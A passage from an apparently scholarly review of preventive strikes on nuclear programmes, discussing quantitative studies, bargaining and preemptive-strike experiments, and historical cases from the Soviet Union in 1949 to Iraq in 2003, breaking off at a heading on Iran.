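Bas and Coe say their findings contradict earlier studies, which had explained attacks mainly by lasting features of the two states. Much of the contradiction arises because Bas and Coe ask when a state is likely to be attacked, rather than which states are likely targets. A history of war and an autocratic government can make one state a more likely target than another, and its progress towards a weapon can still determine when an attack becomes likely. In Coe's earlier version of the model, most changes in behaviour over time result from chance, which affects when the programme advances and when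 the rival finds out.

The results probably also depend on which cases a study includes. A state that is already at war risks little more by bombing a nuclear plant as well, so it has no reason to wait until the programme is close to success. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Combining wartime raids like these with peacetime strikes can obscure how much a programme's progress affects the decision to attack.

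### How firm is the result?

The difference in actual attacks depends on very few events. Even if all 219 cases had been near success, 6 per cent of them would be only 13 attacks, and the true number must be lower. If 50 were near success, for example, the reported rates would mean about three attacks in each group, and moving one attack from the near group to the other would cut the ratio between the two rates roughly in half.

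There are more cases in which a country seriously considered an attack, but they require more judgement. Bas and Coe had few intelligence estimates from any country except the United States, so they usually assumed that other potential attackers saw what the Americans saw. For South Africa, they assumed that the Soviet Union thought after 1976 that the country was close to a bomb, because it had detected a nuclear test site. That discovery also led Moscow to consider an attack. When the same evidence is used to judge both whether a bomb seemed near and whether a rival considered a strike, the two are bound to be correlated. Bas and Coe also had to guess at some events after 2000, such as whether the United States considered attacking Libya in 2003, but leaving out these guesses did not change the overall result.

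Two of the best-known preventive strikes, Israel's bombings of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's reactor in 2007, do not fit the prediction. Bas and Coe assumed that no rival thought either country was near success before it was attacked. Neither country had finished building the reactor it would have needed to make plutonium, so by this measure Israel attacked both programmes early.

Israel's choice makes more sense if its deadline was the reactor's start-up rather than the completion of a bomb. Once a reactor is running, bombing it could scatter radioactive material over a wide area. Israel had years before either country could have built a weapon, but much less time to strike with an acceptable risk of contamination. A study that measured the time left for an effective strike might find a stronger link with attacks than Bas and Coe did, but it would need evidence about what each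 potential attacker could destroy and when.

### Why the rarity of preemptive war does not settle the matter

Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) is sometimes cited as evidence that fear of a rival's next move rarely causes war. Reiter searched the interstate wars since 1816 for preemptive ones and found only three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

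Reiter's count is good evidence that mutual fear of surprise attack rarely starts a war by itself. It is much less useful for understanding attacks on nuclear programmes, because most of those are preventive. A government can have a preventive motive for years while a rival's programme advances, but it has a preemptive motive only in the days or hours when it believes an attack is coming.

Counts of wars also leave out most strikes on nuclear plants, because scholars usually require about a thousand battle deaths before they call a conflict a war. Israel's attack on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann, so it would not be counted even if it closely fitted the theory of preventive war.

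Finally, an event can be rare because the circumstances that lead to it are rare. Few states have come close to getting a nuclear weapon while a hostile rival had the means to stop them. To judge how dangerous that situation is, researchers need to know how often it ended in an attack, and they cannot learn that from a count of all wars since 1816.

### What it means to be near a weapon

The studies of latency and conflict look less contradictory once their measures are side by side.

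| Study | What counts as being near a weapon | Outcome studied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobek and colleagues | Progress in a weapons programme | Military attack over any issue | More likely |
| Bas and Coe | American estimate of four years or less | Attack on the programme | About three times as likely |
| Bas and Coe | American estimate of four years or less | Serious consideration of attack | Over fourteen times as likely |
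| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Having an enrichment or plutonium separation plant | Military disputes | Less likely |
| Mehta and Whitlark | Having an enrichment or plutonium separation plant | Security benefits | Few |

The studies that find a higher risk of attack look at states trying to build a bomb, while the one that finds protection looks at states with the technology, most of which were not trying to build one. This fits Fuhrmann's distinction between restrained states and those racing for a bomb, but it does not prove that restraint protects a state. States may show restraint because they have few serious enemies, which would also explain why nobody attacks them.

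A rival has to decide which group a state belongs to from incomplete intelligence, without the archives that researchers can consult later, so it can get the answer wrong. How well restraint protects a state therefore depends on whether the rival recognises that restraint.

### States that stop, hide or never start

Fear of attack can also distort the record by leading some states to stop before a rival has to decide whether to strike. Suppose that ten states want a bomb and that rivals would attack five of them if all ten came close. If four of those five foresee this and stop early, the record will contain six states that came close and one attack, a rate of 17 per cent. The rate would have been 50 per cent if none had stopped.

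The states that do continue may be those that expect no attack. Bas and Coe concede that perhaps no state would ever have found it worthwhile to attack the programmes of Australia, Egypt, South Korea, Argentina or Brazil, or Iran's under the Shah. Excluding these cases did not change the direction of their results, but it does not account for programmes that governments abandoned, or never began, because they expected an attack.

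Hidden programmes create a different problem, because a rival cannot respond to progress it has not discovered. Counting the years before discovery would make progress look less dangerous than it is. Bas and Coe therefore start each episode when the likely attackers began watching the programme. For Syria that was 2005, when the United States discovered the reactor site, although the programme had begun in 2001. Their result applies to programmes that rivals know about, and does not estimate how often a state escapes attack by keeping its programme secret.

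### The missing measure

None of these studies measured breakout time directly. Fuhrmann classifies a state with an enrichment or separation programme as partially latent if it has only laboratory equipment, which cannot make enough material for a bomb, and as fully latent if it has a pilot or commercial plant that can. He predicts that full latency will have stronger effects. But Iran would count as fully latent both in 2016, when it needed about a year to produce the material for one weapon, and in 2025, when it needed less than a week.

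Bas and Coe's measure is also too coarse for this purpose. They estimate the time until a state has a weapon, rather than the time until it has the material for one, and they group programmes four years from success with those that could finish next month. Their finding supports the view that a state's rivals grow more dangerous to it as it gets closer to a bomb, but it cannot show how much the danger grows when breakout time falls from a year to a month, or from a month to a week.

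Measuring breakout time more finely would not give researchers many more cases. Fuhrmann cites figures showing that eighteen countries had tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges and only seven had succeeded. Those seven took an average of ten years to build a first demonstration plant and fifteen to build a large one. Even if researchers had a yearly estimate for every country, most of the sharp drops in breakout time would come from a handful of programmes, and many of them from Iran's.

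## Experiments: when people choose to strike first

No published experiment on striking a nuclear programme appears to vary how close the programme is to a weapon or how certain the intelligence is, so the effect of breakout time on the decision to attack is untested. But experimenters have tested several of the motives that attackers have in the formal models.

### What the public would support

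In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked people in the United States and Britain about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy and other details, such as its alliances. When the country was a democracy, support for a military strike was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States.

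Respondents saw a nuclear-armed democracy as less of a threat than a nuclear-armed autocracy and thought it more wrong to attack one. Their expectations of cost or failure mattered much less. This supports Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that attackers tend to choose autocratic targets. In the historical record those targets also had dangerous enemies, but Tomz and Weeks's imaginary countries were otherwise identical. Since every respondent read the same six-month deadline, the experiment cannot show whether a six-day deadline would have changed their answers.

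Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has published survey results that are more relevant to breakout time because they compare stages of a threat. Few respondents thought a strike would be legitimate against an adversary that had only the capability to strike or had only made verbal threats. It made almost no difference whether the threat was nuclear or conventional. But neither stage indicates how much time is left.

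Other surveys have found more willingness to attack. Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019) summarises a survey by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and YouGov, which gave 3,000 Americans a scenario in which North Korea had just tested a long-range missile. Among many who favoured an attack, support did not fall significantly when the scenario had American nuclear weapons killing a million North Korean civilians. North Korea already had nuclear weapons, so these people were not trying to stop it from getting its first.

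More recent work varies the strike instead of the threat. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment in which David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked Americans to judge strikes that differed in weapon type, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Respondents preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even when those strikes were less likely to work. So a leader might struggle to win support for an early attack just by arguing that a later one would be less effective.

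### Bargaining before power shifts

Laboratory games test the commitment problem more directly, because participants play for money and know exactly how much stronger their opponent will become. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 students play Fearon's model in pairs.

In each period, player A offers player B a share of a dollar. If B accepts, they split the dollar and the game may go on to another period. If B refuses, each pays 20 cents and a computer picks a winner, who takes the whole dollar in that period and every later one. B represents the declining state, with a 70 per cent chance of winning in the first period but only 30 per cent from the second period on.

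Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each period. At 70 per cent, fighting at once was worth about $2.13 to B on average. Even if A gave up the whole first dollar, peace was worth at most $1.56, so B should always have fought. At 30 per cent, the later periods mattered much less. Fighting was worth only 80 cents, and B should have accepted any first offer of 73 cents or more.

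The students took time to respond to this difference. In the first half of the experiment, they refused 54 per cent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 55 per cent when it was not. In the second half, the rates were 63 and 51 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The evidence is much stronger for offers of at least 70 cents, where the refusal rates in the second half were 61 and 35 per cent.

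In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) varied the size of the shift in power between players. In their experiment, 230 students in Nanjing bargained over two prizes of 10 tokens each, one after the other. Only the player whose power was declining could start a war, which cost each side 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20.

In the basic version, the declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the first stage and a 30 per cent chance in the second. War in the first stage was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in that stage and had no reason to offer anything afterwards, so the model predicts war. When Abbink and his colleagues cut the first-stage chance to 70 per cent, war was worth only 9 tokens and a peaceful bargain became possible. They also ran a version that kept the drop from 80 to 30 per cent but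 forced the rising player to honour a promise about the second prize.

The table covers only generous offers, and Tingley's figures are from the second half of his experiment.

| Experiment | Situation | First offer | Model's prediction | Share who fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tingley | Game likely to continue | 70 cents or more | Always fight | 61% |
| Tingley | Game likely to end | 70 cents or more | Accept 73 cents or more | 35% |
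| Abbink and colleagues | Larger shift | 10 tokens | Always fight | 47% |
| Abbink and colleagues | Smaller shift | 10 tokens | Never fight | 25% |
| Abbink and colleagues | Larger shift, binding promise | 11 tokens or more over both stages | Never fight | 32% |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, but they range from 15 to 26 percentage points, while the model predicts close to 100. Caution probably explains some of the decisions not to attack. A declining player in Nanjing who received an offer of 10 tokens could keep them or take a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 15 tokens and a 20% chance of losing 5. On average, the gamble was better by one token, worth about three US cents.

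A quarter of declining players fought when they were offered 10 tokens, even though war was worth only 9. This is harder to explain, but Abbink and colleagues suspect that some cared about fairness, because a few also fought in the second stage, where fighting was never the profitable choice.

Rising players could also announce what they would offer in the second stage. Non-binding announcements had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought. Declining players were right to be sceptical, since second-stage offers in the basic version averaged about half a token out of ten. Binding promises reduced war, but even an enforceable deal can fail because it isn't generous enough. With binding promises, 42 per cent of the combined offers were still below the 11 tokens that war was worth, and declining players responded to those by fighting 60 per cent of the time.

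Players also fought less often when they could chat beforehand or faced the same partner repeatedly. When war cost each side 9 tokens instead of 5, they almost never fought if the first offer was large enough, and when it cost only 1 token, they fought more often. This fits the formal models, in which a government that expects to lose little in an air campaign has more reason to attack than one that expects a long war.

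In *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, Dong and Huang (2026) have registered a follow-up in which trade makes both sides richer but speeds up the shift in power. They expect moderate trade to lead to war and extensive trade to keep the peace, because the declining side could then threaten severe sanctions.

None of these bargaining games varies the time before the shift, which always comes after one period, as both players know. Tingley varied the chance that the game would last long enough for the shift to matter, which is related to breakout time but not the same. A closer test would let the weapon arrive by chance, as in Bas and Coe's model, and vary how likely it was to arrive in the next round.

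### Striking out of fear

The declining players in Nanjing had no reason to fear an attack, because their opponents could not start a war. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game in which fear of attack is the main reason to strike. Two strangers at separate computers start with 1,500 yen each and have a limited time, such as a minute, to decide whether to press a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, makes the other player lose 1,000 yen and disables the other player's button.

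Suppose one player presses within the first second and the other a moment later. The faster player leaves with 1,400 yen and the slower one with 500, because the slower player's press has no effect. If both had waited until time ran out, each would have left with 1,500 yen. The faster player has in effect paid 100 yen to remove the risk of losing 1,000.

Pressing the button makes financial sense only for a player who thinks the other might press it. Let *q* be the chance that the other player presses, and suppose that both are equally fast. A player who presses will then get 950 yen on average if the other also presses, halfway between 1,400 and 500. Pressing is better than waiting if

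$$1{,}400(1-q) + 950q > 1{,}500(1-q) + 500q$$

which is true when *q* is above about 18 per cent. As in Schelling's model, a player should hold back below the threshold and attack above it.

Half of the 32 players in the first study pressed the button. In a control condition, only one player in each pair had a working button. That player had nothing to fear, so the only remaining motive was spite. Just one of 26 pressed. In a second study, about 30 per cent of 132 players pressed.

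These rates are well above 18 per cent, so the players who attacked out of fear had judged the danger correctly. They would still have earned more if everybody had waited.

In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi repeated the game with less to lose. Each player started with 1,000 yen and lost 500 if attacked. By the same calculation, pressing now paid only if the chance of being attacked was above 33 per cent. Of 176 students, 19 per cent pressed, so this time the attackers would have done better on average by waiting.

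Fear still seems to have been the main motive. Players who pressed the button had worried more that the other player would press first, and only five of the 176 said they would be happier with a successful attack than with mutual restraint. The lower attack rate suggests that people strike less often when they would lose less by moving second. But the two amounts come from separate studies, so this evidence is weaker than if one experiment had tested both.

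In Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), players faced a similar choice during an arms race. They could stock weapons, and an attack removed the rival's capacity to strike. Deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's stocks. This partly supports Fuhrmann's deterrence by doubt, but a state that suspects its rival has a hidden weapon is in a different position from one that has found an unfinished programme.

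### Fear of attack and fear of weakness

The two kinds of game test different motives. The opponent in the preemptive strike game can attack now but will never grow stronger, whereas the rising player in the Nanjing game cannot attack but will soon be able to demand nearly everything. Abbink and his colleagues took away the rising player's right to start a war so that nobody could mistake a preventive attack for a preemptive one.

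A government watching a state approach its first bomb is closer to the declining player in Nanjing, because its motive is mainly preventive. When power was about to shift sharply, about half of the declining players attacked an opponent who could not hurt them, which was the more profitable choice on average. This is compatible with the control condition of the preemptive strike game, where people rarely attacked a harmless opponent, because doing so there only lost them money.

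In a real crisis, a rival that expects the threshold state to fire its missiles first can fear an immediate attack as well as future weakness. Neither experiment combines the two motives, so they cannot show whether a short breakout time increases both fears.

### What volunteers can show about leaders

The formal models depend on the relative size of gains and losses, not the absolute amounts, so students playing for a few dollars can test the logic. Tingley sees no clear reason why leaders would respond to a shift in power in the opposite way from students. He expects people with more experience of such situations to behave more as the model predicts, as his students did after practice. Leaders get no practice rounds before a real nuclear crisis, though they have advisers.

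The attack rates are much less likely to carry over to real governments than the direction of the effects. In the 2017 version of the preemptive strike game, 30 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women pressed the button, while the 2013 studies had found no significant difference between men and women. Because the rates change this much with the participants and the payoffs, they are a poor guide to how often a cabinet would order a strike.

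Discussions with colleagues do not necessarily produce restraint either. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had individuals and groups of three play the preemptive strike game against each other. The attack rate was highest when a group faced a lone opponent.

The players' certainty is a bigger limitation of the games than the choice of participants. Players in the bargaining games know their exact chance of winning, when power will shift and that a victory will settle the matter. In disputes over breakout, governments argue about all three, and their advisers may be wrong about each one. An experiment with real ministers would have the same weakness if it gave them the same information.

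The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees. Public support made participants more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It also affected whether they thought a national leader would order the strike. The experiment did not cover conventional attacks on a nuclear programme, but it suggests that public attitudes could influence a decision to launch one, even if leaders weigh the risks differently from the public.

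## Historical cases before 2025: who attacked, who held back and what followed

The players in these experiments knew exactly when power would shift, but governments thinking about attacking a nuclear programme have had to rely on intelligence estimates, some of which were badly wrong.

### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1949

In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The United States lost its chance to attack before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons while it still believed it had years to decide.

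According to HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*, Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell promoted military action to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. George Lincoln, an American army planner, wrote that a first blow might be desirable but was "not politically feasible under our system".

A preventive attack on the Soviet Union would also have been very hard to carry out. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. It had no satellites or high-altitude spy planes to find nuclear sites deep inside the Soviet Union, so it would have had to attack the country as a whole rather than just the nuclear programme. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities and concluded that the bombing would not by itself force a surrender or seriously weaken the Soviet army's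 ability to advance into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore have retaliated severely even before it had an atomic bomb.

### China, 1963 to 1964

One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Another official remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents to show that his administration went well beyond such talk.

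In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, advised that open force against China was unrealistic unless the Soviet Union helped or at least approved. They warned that China might retaliate, and that even if it gave in and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, nobody could be sure it would comply. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

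Planners then looked at ways to act without him. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid, but Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, a nuclear site in northern China, without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

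Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. In the formal models' terms, the coming shift in power was too small to justify a war. A second study, which he finished in April 1964, found that an attack would delay the Chinese program by perhaps four or five years. The United States might not have found all the targets, and China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

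On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that a Chinese nuclear test was preferable to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved their recommendation the same day. They left open the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador rejected the idea ten days later. The presidential election was weeks away, though Burr and Richelson cannot say how much it influenced the decision.

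American intelligence analysts wrongly assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. On 26 August they estimated that China would not have enough material to test a bomb before the end of the year. But the enrichment plant at Lanzhou had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January, and Chinese workers had assembled the first device a week before the estimate. Robert Johnson had thought that Lanzhou might never be finished. A commando raid on Baotou alone would not have affected the bomb, because its uranium came from Lanzhou.

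China tested the device on 16 October and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The attacks on its neighbours that Kennedy had feared did not follow, and Burr and Richelson judge that bombing the programme would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, but restraint also had a downside. Robert Johnson had listed removing India's immediate reason to build a bomb among the advantages of a strike, and India exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

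### North Korea, 1994

Thirty years later, in May 1994, North Korea began removing spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel held enough plutonium for about five or six bombs, and American intelligence agencies thought the country might already have separated enough for one or two. William Perry, the US defence secretary, had a plan to destroy the site with precision-guided bombs. American planners thought the strike would work, and Perry's staff were confident that it would not spread radioactive material.

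Perry worried most about how North Korea would respond to a strike. It had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, predicted, "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south" (quoted in Reiter, 2005, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*). Military planners expected a war to kill or wound 52,000 Americans and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first ninety days. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, opposed a strike.

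The bombing would also have missed any plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden. So it might have started a major war and still left the country with material for a bomb.

Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and in October the two governments signed an agreement that froze the reactor and kept the spent fuel under inspection. The freeze lasted about eight years. The agreement began to collapse in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Restraint did not prevent a North Korean bomb, but it delayed further plutonium production for longer than Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China's nuclear program.

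### Osirak, 1981

Israel had plenty of reason to fear Iraq's nuclear programme. In 1975 Iraq tried to buy a French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to that purpose. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". By 1981 Israel expected the reactor to start up within months. On 7 June eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, and all the pilots returned safely.

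How soon the reactor could have supplied a bomb depends on how much plutonium it could have produced each year. The estimates Reiter collects range from 1 kg, by the CIA, to 25 kg, by Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid. The table converts them into the time needed to produce 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to produce 8 kg |
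|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 4 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |

The Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical. Shortly after the raid, it thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead.

All these figures assume that nobody would stop Iraq from making plutonium. French technicians were always at the reactor and reported daily, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have withheld.

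### Did the raid delay Iraq's bomb?

Ehud Barak claimed in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Iraq did not have a bomb when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991, and inspectors dismantled its programme after that war. Tamsett argues that Iraq lacked a bomb in 1991 largely because Israel had destroyed the reactor, which forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, and this proved too difficult to finish in time.

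Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, agrees that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder route. But she finds, from new Iraqi sources, that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, and that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. The report of an American investigation after the 2003 invasion, quoted by Arms Control Wonk in *Osirak Revisited* (2005), similarly concluded that the loss of the reactor drove Iraq to enrich uranium in secret by the mid-1980s.

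Reiter thinks Iraq was already seeking a bomb, because Saddam had ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build one. The evidence for that order comes from Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who later defected and whom several people have accused of exaggeration. Imad Khadduri, another former nuclear scientist, denies that Iraq had a weapons programme before the raid, but he may have reasons to play down his country's intentions. Israel started the programme it meant to stop if Khadduri and Braut-Hegghammer are right, or drove an existing one out of sight and made it larger if Reiter is.

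By Reiter's figures, Iraq's nuclear programme grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase in both staff and funding. Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants.

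Some of this might have happened anyway, because Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave Saddam another motive for a bomb. But the war does not explain why he raised the subject with Jafar by complaining about Israel, or why the new plants were secret.

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends mostly on whether inspectors would have detected plutonium production. If the reactor had started up at the end of 1981 and nobody had interfered, Iraq would have had 8 kg of plutonium by the end of 1989, even at the slow rate the CIA estimated. Jafar expected uranium enrichment, which Iraq pursued instead, to produce enough for one bomb in 1993 or 1994. That is a delay of about four years, or longer using the other estimates in the table. But if France had noticed and stopped supplying fuel, Iraq would have got no bomb from Osirak, and the raid would have delayed nothing.

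Reiter makes a strong case that France would have noticed cheating at the reactor, and Hamza conceded in 2003 that such cheating would have been difficult. Foreign technicians would have been at the reactor, whereas the inspectors who missed Iraq's enrichment programme throughout the 1980s had no access to the secret sites.

Plutonium alone would not have given Iraq a weapon either. By 1991 its scientists had still not worked out how to make the explosive lenses that compress the core or the device that starts the chain reaction. They would have faced these problems whichever material they used, so Reiter doubts that Iraq could have had a bomb by the Gulf War even if Israel had not attacked.

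The raid looks like a success partly because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimates that without the invasion Iraq could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 and, by 1997, enough for three more each year. Israel would then have faced a larger programme than the one it had bombed, and one that neither it nor the inspectors had found.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

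Israel's second raid, on a reactor in Syria, had a better result than its first. Syria was building the plutonium reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside the building and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American agencies were confident that the building was a reactor and thought it was close to starting up. They were much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a bomb. Bush refused to attack on that evidence and proposed diplomacy.

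Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Israel then said nothing in public about the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Syria denied that it had lost a reactor. It cleared the ruins, put up another building and never rebuilt the reactor.

Israel and the United States had much the same evidence, so their decisions differed for other reasons. Israel had more to fear from a Syrian bomb because it borders Syria. Bush, after Iraq, could not risk being wrong again about a weapons programme.

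Syria may have given up because it had little nuclear expertise of its own. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes are more likely to backfire against countries with advanced nuclear capabilities, which have the skills to rebuild in secret. Iraq was not very advanced in 1981, but it had hundreds of scientists and a lot of oil money. Syria relied on North Korea, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

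### Iraq, 2003

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to stop a nuclear programme that no longer existed. American intelligence agencies had estimated in October 2002 that Iraq could build a bomb within a year if it bought the fissile material abroad. If it had to produce its own, they expected a bomb between 2007 and 2009.

By then inspectors were about to provide better information. In January, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei expected to be able to give "credible assurance" within a few months that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme (*IAEA chief*, UN News, 2003). On 7 March, according to a United Nations record, he told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its programme. The invasion began on 20 March.

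Debs and Monteiro argue that the 2003 Iraq war was mistaken but rational. In their model, a state may attack without proof if it cannot rule out a secret programme. They think the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed American leaders' trust that their intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time, and made the possible consequences of an Iraqi bomb look much worse. Another war against Iraq also looked easy after the victory of 1991.

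The comparison with North Korea supports this argument. North Korea really was building a bomb, yet the United States did not attack it. North Korean artillery would have made a war far more destructive, and because the country could already deter an invasion, a bomb would have changed less.

David Lake objected that Washington was not unsure, writing on The Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, that almost everyone, including the whole administration, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. The objection is weaker than it looks, because in the worked example based on this model, attacking without proof became the better choice once the chance of a secret programme passed 44 per cent, and a government that is certain has passed that point. The model cannot explain how Washington became so sure of something false. Debs and Monteiro themselves describe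 the American fear differently, as a response to an unlikely disaster that leaders chose to treat as certain.

The timing of the invasion is a more serious problem for Debs and Monteiro's account. In their model, better information makes war less likely, and inspectors were providing that information. They call the inspection results ambiguous. That was fair for chemical and biological weapons, where Iraq had left questions unanswered, but their theory is about the nuclear programme, and ElBaradei's findings consistently showed no sign that Iraq had revived it. If a bomb was probably at least four years away, waiting until the summer would have added little risk.

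Waiting did have other drawbacks. The United States could not keep its large army in the Gulf indefinitely, and Iraq had let the inspectors back in only under threat of invasion. American officials also remembered that inspectors had missed Iraq's enrichment programme in the 1980s. To the extent that the Osirak raid drove that programme into hiding, it may have made the later inspectors' findings harder to believe.

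Saddam could have tried much harder to prove his innocence. Lake argues that he didn't because he wanted Iran and potential opponents at home to think he might have such weapons. Debs and Monteiro accept that this may be true but point out that he had been addressing those audiences for more than a decade without causing an invasion.

Lake's best criticism is that the administration considered what it would take to remove Saddam but hardly considered what it would take to govern Iraq afterwards. The war led to years of insurgency and killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. If the administration had estimated all this realistically, peace might have come out as the better choice under the same model.

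Scholars also dispute whether fear of a bomb was the real motive for invading Iraq. Stieb (2023) divides them into a security school, which includes Debs, and a hegemony school, which sees the weapons as a pretext for a war to preserve American dominance. The security school mostly believes the reasons officials gave, while the hegemony school thinks officials have every incentive to hide less respectable ones. Both rely on a small share of the documents. If the hegemony school is right, Debs and Monteiro have explained the public case for the war rather than its cause.

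### What separated the attacks from the decisions to wait

| Case | How far off the bomb seemed | What an attack involved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949 | Probably four years | A war against the whole country, with unknown nuclear sites | No attack |
| China, 1964 | Months | Many flights against distant sites, with a risk of retaliation | No attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | Possibly there already | One known site, but probably a war in Korea | No attack |
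| Iraq, 1981 | At least a year after start-up, on Israel's figures | One known reactor and little risk of retaliation | Israel attacked |
| Syria, 2007 | More than a year | One known reactor and a manageable risk of retaliation | Israel attacked |
| Iraq, 2003 | Four years or more, without foreign material | An invasion that looked cheap | The United States and its allies invaded |

The two programmes that looked closest to a bomb, China's and North Korea's, were not attacked. Leaders' fear does not explain the difference either, since Kennedy was as alarmed about China as Israeli leaders were about Iraq. In all three attacks, the attacker believed that it could remove the threat and that the consequences would be bearable. In the other three cases, American leaders either had no way to remove the threat by force or expected the consequences to be far too severe.

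In *Preventive War*, Levy uses several of the same cases to argue that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack when it takes a rival across an important threshold, such as getting a nuclear weapon. His examples include both Israeli raids and the American debate over striking North Korea. The threshold explains why leaders in all three cases considered attacking, but not why Israel went ahead and the United States didn't.

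These six cases are too few to contradict Bas and Coe's finding that attacks are more common when a bomb seems near. A programme close to success may also be harder to destroy, a problem Israel avoided by bombing reactors before they started up.

The attacker may matter as much as the target. Israel carried out two of the three attacks, and the United States made all three decisions to wait. A small country that expects to be a bomb's first victim may accept risks that a distant superpower would not. Al-Kibar suggests this, because the two governments disagreed about what to do with the same building. The targets also differed in strength. The Soviet Union and China were large countries that could have fought a long war, while Iraq and Syria were much weaker than their attackers.

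These cases are famous because a government attacked or came close to attacking. They leave out programmes that no rival thought worth bombing and those that governments gave up before the question arose. The evidence is also uneven. Historians can read what officials advised about China before anyone knew the outcome, but for the Israeli raids and the invasion of Iraq they depend much more on what the people responsible said afterwards.

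## Iran from 2023 to 2026: a threshold state attacked twice

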